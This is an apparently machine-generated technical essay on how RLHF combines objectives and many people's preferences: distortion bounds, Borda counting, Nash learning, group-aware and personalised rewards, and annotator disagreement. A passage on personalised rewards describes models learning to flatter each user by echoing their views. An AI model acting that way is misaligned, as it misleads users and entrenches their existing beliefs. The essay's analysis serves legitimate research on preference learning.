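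$$\Delta r_m\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

Training on a single total score improves a quality, such as accuracy, if answers that score well on that quality also tend to have high totals. Suppose an answer gets one point each for being short, clear and correct, and the model writes either a short, clear, wrong answer or a long, muddled, correct one. The wrong answer gets 2 points and the correct one gets 1, so training on the total makes the model less accurate. Accuracy would have to be worth more than 2 points to reverse this.

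Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises the weight of any reward whose covariance with the training signal drops too low. On a set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights, though accuracy with COVER still fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by contrast, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference, and most of the other methods improved all three qualities together. The same weights can therefore produce different trade-offs in different models.

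### Fixing the trade-off late

Developers can also train a separate copy of a model for each quality and then average the copies' parameters in any proportion they like. Like the other remedies, this keeps the qualities apart for a while and then merges them:

| Remedy | What it keeps separate | What it merges | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Labels and models for helpfulness and harm | Fourteen kinds of harm into one cost, then reward and cost through $\lambda$ | Developers set the limit, and training adjusts $\lambda$ |
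| Attribute-wise reward models | A score for each attribute | All attributes, through a gate or an average | Developers, or a trained gate |
| Averaging separately trained models | A copy of the model for each quality | The copies' parameters | Whoever picks the proportions |
| GDPO | A normalised advantage for each reward | The advantages, in a weighted sum | Developers |
| COVER | The covariance of each reward with the training signal | The rewards, in a weighted sum | Developers set a floor, and training adjusts the weights |

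Some merging of qualities into one score is unavoidable, because a model has to send one answer, and any consistent rule for choosing among a finite set of answers amounts to a ranking, which numbers can express. But the qualities need to be merged only when an answer is chosen. Standard RLHF fixes the trade-off between them much earlier, when an annotator gives a single verdict on a pair, and nobody can later recover from that verdict how the answers compared on each quality. Dai and colleagues collected two labels for each pair, which can still be reweighted to strike a different balance.

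Several methods use this. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes work on policies that take a user's weights as input, so one model covers a range of trade-offs. Those that combine rewards linearly still miss compromises like the balanced answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. Vamplew and colleagues' case for separate rewards is strongest here, because a medical service and a joke-writing app could use the same model with different settings.

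Choosing late takes more work at the start, because annotators have to answer several questions about each pair and developers have to train and store more models. It also can't leave the whole decision to the user. A company that offered a harmlessness setting would have to choose a minimum itself to stop people from turning it down to zero.

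## One score for many people

Even if each annotator weighed helpfulness against harmlessness consistently, annotators would differ from one another, and the reward model would still give each answer a single score. Developers rarely choose a rule for combining many people's preferences into that score, so fitting the Bradley-Terry model determines the rule by default.

### A majority that cares less

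Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and its users fall into two groups. Their utilities for the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

| Group | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all users | | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with that user's own utilities $u$, so the user picks A over B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(A)-u(B)))$. Here $\beta$ is the sharpness of people's choices, not the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta=0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they more reliably pick the answer they value more. With $\beta=10$, a majority user picks A with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95%, and a minority user picks it about once in 22,000 comparisons. Overall, A wins 57% of the time.

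The reward model learns from the pooled choices, so it scores A about 0.29 higher than B. A policy trained to give A produces an average utility of 0.42, whereas giving B would produce 0.64. Training also exaggerates the majority's lead. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 95% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse".

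The fit goes wrong because the logistic curve flattens out. The majority's gap of 0.3 moves the probability 45 percentage points away from an even split, and the minority's gap of 1 can move it by at most 50. Minority users care more than three times as much, but this barely shows in their choices. With a lower $\beta$, people choose less reliably, but their choices reveal more about how strongly they feel. If $\beta$ were 1, A would win only 45% of comparisons and the fit would correctly put B first.

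*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a formula for this bias when utilities are linear and the data follow a bell curve. RLHF then recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, where each user's weight is the average slope of the logistic curve at that user's reward gaps. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so users with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

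### Counting wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on more than two answers ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others in the pool.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering any one answer's score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

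$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the pool of rival answers $z$, and $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The right-hand side is the Borda count, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the scores predict. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

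If people always choose the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile in people's rankings. Percentiles don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they do not conclude that strong feelings should always count in full.

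The fit ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are equally scattered around the average for every answer, because their disagreement then cancels out. The disagreement doesn't cancel out when people agree about one answer and split sharply over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the order if the ratings were accurate and meant the same thing for everyone.

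Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants answer A to win and sees answer B as its main rival can lower B's average win rate by marking B as worse than answers that are really inferior.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule for settling disagreements to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one.

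### Cycles, copies and unanimous votes

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As with one judge's cyclic choices, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, but whichever answer a policy gives, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

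Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, judge voting rules by axioms. One axiom is that an answer that beats every rival head-to-head, called a Condorcet winner, must come first. Another is that adding near-copies of an answer must not change the result.

A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons can rank another answer above the one the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and sampling then adds C, a clumsier rewording of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still beats each rival with 60% of the vote. But B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model can also rank answers differently from their average utility, even when the majority chooses the answer with the higher average utility in every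 pair.

Near-copies are common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. How many reach the annotators depends on how developers sampled and filtered the text, and has little to do with what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. To use it, developers have to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

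A third axiom is unanimity: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score. Borda counting satisfies this, but a trained reward model may not, because its parameters affect the scores of all answers at once. For example, if people prefer the longer answer in most pairs, a reward model whose only input is length will score long answers higher, even in a pair where everyone prefers the short one. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and others that extends this to models with many features. For every loss function in a wide class that includes the standard one, a linear reward model will reverse a unanimous preference for some set of answers and annotators.

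A follow-up, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), describes the annotators' own preferences in that setting as linear in the same features. The reversal can therefore happen even when the features capture what people care about. Ge and colleagues also adapted a voting rule that guarantees the axioms they studied. Their theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common, and perfect unanimity is rare.

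### The minority's reward

In the first example, the majority's choices imply a score gap of 3 in favour of A, and the minority's imply a gap of 10 in favour of B. The fitted gap of 0.29 describes neither group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) turns this observation into an impossibility argument: RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. The proposed remedy is to learn a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and train the policy for whichever group does worst:

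$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, and with the true utilities as rewards, the best policy in the example gives A 46% of the time and B 54% of the time. Both groups then get an average utility of 0.54. The minority does much better than under the single reward, but the average for all users is lower than the 0.64 they would get from B alone. No single policy can give both groups more than 0.54, so separate rewards do not remove the conflict. They let developers choose who bears it.

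The remedy also needs information that comparisons do not contain, because comparisons do not set the zero point of each group's scores. If the majority's scores were all 1 higher, the minority would always count as worse off, and the method would always give B. To identify the worst-off group, someone has to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility RLHF can lose when people disagree. Their measure, distortion, divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case:

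$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\mathcal{D},\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\,\tau}\;\frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_f)}$$

$U$ is average utility, $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of users, $\pi_f$ is the policy that method $f$ produces, and $\tau$ is the permitted KL divergence. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility. In the first example, RLHF loses a factor of 0.64/0.42, about 1.5, if the KL divergence is not limited.

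The analysis assumes utilities between 0 and 1, choices that follow each user's own Bradley-Terry model, and an unlimited number of users. Even then, if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\kappa=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't show which answer is best on average. Let $\beta$ be 10 again, and suppose that 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer's average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other answer, but the data would look identical if a different answer were the special one. A method that uses only these comparisons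 therefore can't do better than picking at random, and when there are many answers, it will nearly always pick the wrong one.

If choice probabilities were a straight-line function of utility gaps, we could calculate average gaps from average win rates, and this problem would disappear. $\kappa$ measures how far the logistic curve bends from a straight line, and is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 5 when $\beta$ is 10. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, which implies that $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $\kappa$ about 2.34.

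| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | At $\beta\approx4.6$ | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $\kappa$ | At least 2.34 | At least $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $\kappa$ | 2.34 | $\kappa$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Above $\kappa$, at most $\kappa^2$ | Above 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

### Nash learning from human feedback

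Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It then looks for a policy that performs as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and in practice the policy trains against versions of itself. If one answer beats all the others head-to-head, the solution without a KL penalty always gives that answer. In the three-person cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time, so no other policy can beat it on average.

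Its distortion bound follows from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For any two policies, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big)$$

where $L=1/4$ is the curve's slope at zero and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ is its average slope over the range where $\beta$ times the utility gap runs from 0 to $\beta$. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Putting that policy in place of $\pi'$ makes the left-hand side at least zero, so the best average utility is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $L/\ell$ equals $\kappa$. The proof for RLHF needs the straight-line bound twice, because Borda counting compares each answer with the whole pool instead of with its best rival. This is where the upper limit of $\kappa^2$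 comes from.

Nash learning does not help with the first example. A beats B with 57% of the vote, so without a KL penalty Nash learning always gives A, and average utility is again 0.42. Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee, but the two methods often agree. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a test of several rules for choosing among 64 sampled answers, with a trained preference model in place of people. In 73.8% of the samples, the Borda winner also beat every other answer head-to-head, so both rules chose it. Cycles at the top could have affected at most about a quarter of the samples, and the Borda rule's overall win rates were close to those of the Nash methods.

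### Where the exponential loss comes from

The most alarming result in the table is that RLHF's distortion grows exponentially under a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove this using an example with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Nearly everyone values $a$ at $1/\beta$, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while a tiny minority values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. When $\beta$ is 10, a minority of two users in 10,000 is enough to make $b$ beat $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does.

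Now suppose that $c$ is 100,000 times as common in the comparison pool as $a$ or $b$. Almost all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ then comes from comparisons with $c$, and the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. Suppose also that the reference policy splits its answers between $a$ and $b$ and produces $c$ so rarely that the KL limit keeps RLHF from moving the policy to $c$. RLHF moves the policy to $b$ instead, which has an average utility of 0.0002. Moving to $a$ would have given 0.1, about 500 times as much.

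The reference policy in this example almost never writes the answer that dominates the comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards and find that, in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$. Here $B$ is a ceiling on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, the best rate any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

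A lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Because $B$ is a logarithm, a 22,000-fold difference in frequency gives a $B$ of only 10.

Whether developers need to worry therefore depends on where their comparisons come from. InstructGPT's comparisons were mostly between answers from fine-tuned models, which is fairly close to the matched case. Rufus-Air's developers used a downloaded reward model, so they have less reason to expect a match. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers would reduce the mismatch, and it also helps against over-optimization.

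The revision removes the strongest claim against RLHF, that disagreement alone can make it exponentially worse than the best policy. The loss proportional to $\beta$ remains, but Nash learning has it too. The revision also concerns only average utility, which can be high even when a policy gives a minority nothing.

Richer data could reduce the remaining loss. The lower bound for every method holds when each user makes a single comparison, because the data then can't link different choices made by the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. Response times could also help, since they carry information about how strongly people feel. Developers lose some of this information when they pool labels without recording who gave them.

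### How much people differ

These problems arise only when people want different answers, and people often want the same ones. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains people's feedback on answers from many language models. Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce a pair of its answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. A single score can handle most pairs like this one, because few people want an outdated answer.

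People do disagree on other questions. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM as part of the evidence that ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on such differences and related topics. Some of the datasets they cover record opinions by country, and others by demographic group. Wu and Bodhwani warn that people with similar backgrounds can still disagree, so a demographic label is a poor guide to what any one person wants.

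Developers can look for divided opinion without knowing who belongs to which group. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that answers people disagree about get a wider range. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with the two sets of instructions standing in for two groups of people. When one version of the model trained on the helpfulness data alone, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and only 53% for the mixture.

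To be cautious, a reward model can rank each answer by the low end of its range. The team tried this on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 25% of cases, and the cautious version of another model did so in 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Ranking by the low end suits safety, but on a question of taste or politics it would favour bland answers because nobody objects to them.

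### Different answers for different groups

If a system knows which group a user belongs to, it does not have to settle the conflict in the first example at all. The majority can get A and the minority B:

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Always B (highest average for one answer) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 |
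| A 46% of the time (best for the worst-off group) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A for the majority, B for the minority | 0.70 | 1 | 0.82 |

Ordinary comparisons are enough to find the last policy, without measuring how strongly either group feels. The majority prefers A in 95% of its comparisons, and the minority prefers B in almost all of its own.

Users belong to many overlapping groups. Someone may be young, a parent and an expert, and training a separate policy for every combination would leave too little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed an algorithm that learns a single policy which takes a user's group memberships into account. Given enough data, it matches the optimal distortion bound for every listed group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows,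 the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. The algorithm therefore needs about ten times as much data in total when the smallest group makes up 1% of users as when it makes up 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single simulated comparison and used other participants' ratings to measure satisfaction. The groups included the whole population and subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning applied to the whole population, and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. Nash learning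 satisfied people more than a random choice on average, but it satisfied several groups less.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning. Random choice did much worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

These tests involved four coffees and six fixed answers, and the researchers did not train a language model. They also chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. The results are good evidence that knowing a user's groups can help a great deal when the groups differ, but developers still have to find such groups among chatbot users.

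### A reward for each person

Personalised reward models go further and try to fit each individual's preferences. No one person provides enough comparisons to train a reward model, so most methods learn a few shared components of preference from many people, then estimate how much each component matters to a new user. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this without a record of who gave which label. Its method finds the main directions in which people's choices vary, then uses a new user's answers to a few questions to set the weight of each direction. An earlier method, variational preference learning, needs annotators' identities and sometimes stops distinguishing between users.

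Kalra and colleagues tested their method on simulated driving and robotics. They point out that research on language models has focused on predicting individual users' choices, and that accurate predictions do not guarantee a policy that behaves as the user wants. Over-optimization is a particular risk because each personal reward is based on only a few choices.

Personalisation may also encourage flattery. If some people like to hear that a policy is wise and others that it is foolish, their preferences partly cancel out in a shared reward. A personal reward reflects only one person's preferences, so a model can score higher by telling each person what they already think. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and cite proposals to limit it. A shared reward can also encourage flattery, because users often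 reveal their opinions in the prompt. If most annotators like agreement, the reward model can learn to reward agreeing with the user.

Pleasing each user is also a different goal from representing a population. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims: covering the range of people's views, following a particular perspective on request, and giving answers in the same proportions as a population would. A model can match the proportions of the whole population but misrepresent every group within it. In their example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%.

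### Who chooses the rule

Some decisions cannot differ from user to user, such as setting the minimum level of harmlessness or choosing how to write a summary that a whole committee will read. For these decisions, someone must choose how to combine people's preferences.

Reasonable rules for combining people's preferences give different results. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but the product of the two halves' utilities is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so a rule that maximizes the product selects the first, which benefits everyone equally. A single comparison from each person doesn't provide enough information to apply such a rule, so the choice of rule also affects what developers should ask annotators.

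*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every preference-learning objective already defines a collective decision rule. Developers who keep the standard loss are choosing Borda counting, even if they don't know it. They could technically replace it with another rule, but it is harder to decide who has the authority to choose one. Users, annotators and the company paying for the training may disagree about that, and a reward model can't resolve the disagreement.

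## Error, disagreement and absent preferences in annotators' choices

Every rule for combining preferences, from Borda counting to Nash learning, assumes that the labels record preferences. Two annotators can choose different answers from the same pair for three possible reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, and would correct the label if someone pointed it out. The two may have different but stable preferences, and would each make the same choice again next week. Or one may have had no settled view and picked an answer because the form required a choice.

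Survey researchers call an answer with no real preference behind it a non-attitude. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

Developers would want to correct annotators' mistakes, choose a fair rule for handling lasting disagreements, and give little weight to choices that reflect no real preference. But all three look the same in the data, where each appears as a label for one answer or the other.

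### How often annotators agree

In an early RLHF experiment on text, people picked the best of four short passages, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its own authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

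With two options, guessing gives 50%, so later figures look better than they are. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

The authors' 60% on four options gives a kappa of 0.47. The datasets that established RLHF did no better, apart from one group of InstructGPT annotators:

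| Labels | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Annotators with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who passed the screening test | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who took no screening test | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's conversations, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

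The summary figures come from Stiennon and colleagues, and the InstructGPT figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, whose unscreened annotators agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attributes Anthropic's low figure partly to the researchers' decision to select crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without checking whether they agreed with others. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

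Annotators do not appear to agree more in newer datasets, though the tasks and scales differ too much to establish a precise trend. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreement among student annotators was 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged the helpfulness of each of 50 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated AI assistants' answers, and each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for rating scales.

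Many of these disagreements are mild. When annotators can call a tie, they seldom pick opposite winners. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and an outside group gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges comparing research ideas gave identical verdicts 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. Without a tie option, some annotators who would have chosen it must pick a winner more or less at random.

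### What 70% agreement could mean

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If each makes an independent slip with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.7\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e\approx0.18$$

The same equation holds if nobody makes a mistake and 18% of people firmly prefer the other answer. Absent preferences can also produce the figure, if everyone agrees on 40% of pairs and chooses at random between the two answers on the rest.

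| Cause | Two people agree | One person, asked twice, agrees | Votes if many people label each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on 18% of choices | 70% | 70% | 82 to 18 on every pair |
| An 18% minority with the opposite view | 70% | 100% | 82 to 18 on every pair |
| Coin tosses on 60% of pairs | 70% | 70% | Even on 60% of pairs, unanimous on the rest |

Collecting more votes on each pair can reveal when annotators have no preference and choose at random, but only asking the same people again can distinguish errors from the views of a dissenting minority. Real datasets mix random choices, errors and disagreement, and most contain only one label per pair, so they provide almost no information about how common each is.

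### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few repeat tests on chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once put to ChatGPT, one generated using personal details about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better.

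These participants agreed with themselves about as often as annotators elsewhere agree with one another. If that is typical, stable differences between annotators can't explain most disagreement. But with only 75 repeats, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

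Another repeat test had the opposite result. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. They disagreed widely, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. But when they rated a pair again after a long delay, in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the first. These annotators seem to have had different standards and applied them consistently, though one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale and they were rating similarity, not preference.

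### Reasons to disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in the answers being compared. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

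The team then read samples of these pairs and noted what might have divided the annotators, sometimes finding several causes for one pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, annotators disagreed over answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. In other pairs, the answers differed in format or were based on different readings of a vague prompt. Errors in the answers were a cause in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

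Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Their evidence shows that people had something to disagree about, but not that anyone would make the same choice twice. Someone with no fixed taste in length could prefer the long answer one day and the short one another.

 

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Pairs who disagreed on this had usually marked much the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. This is evidence against misreading and suggests that people draw the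 line between the two labels in different places. But the same pattern would appear if a person's own line moved from day to day, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish different thresholds from noise with three labels per post.

Forced choices can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately. A person asked when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Two people who accept both dates could still pick different ones if they had to choose, and the dataset would record a disagreement.

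On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79% is not evidence that the accepted answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

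### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
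|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference, put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
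| Genuine preference, not yet firm | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers picked these cases because the ratings differed, so the counts don't measure how common instability is. Their estimates of its frequency vary widely. Ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items in one count, and in 55% of 43,933 pairs in another. The types also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could care about the content. Someone who rated a friendly greeting 10 out of 100 may have misused the slider, which would make the rating a slip.

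Ghafouri and colleagues' second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Its designers sought out prompts that divide people. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

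### What filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful. Filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives a smaller effect than the headline figure. In simulated panels of five, filtering out the inconsistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Using only the inconsistent annotators changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The verdict on some prompts near the midpoint would probably flip with any change of panel.

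The researchers also defined inconsistency in an unusual way. They measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. By this measure, someone who gives every self-harm prompt 95 is more consistent than someone who gives a high rating to a request for methods and a low one to a question about prevention. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request on its details, and it would be risky to discard the second group.

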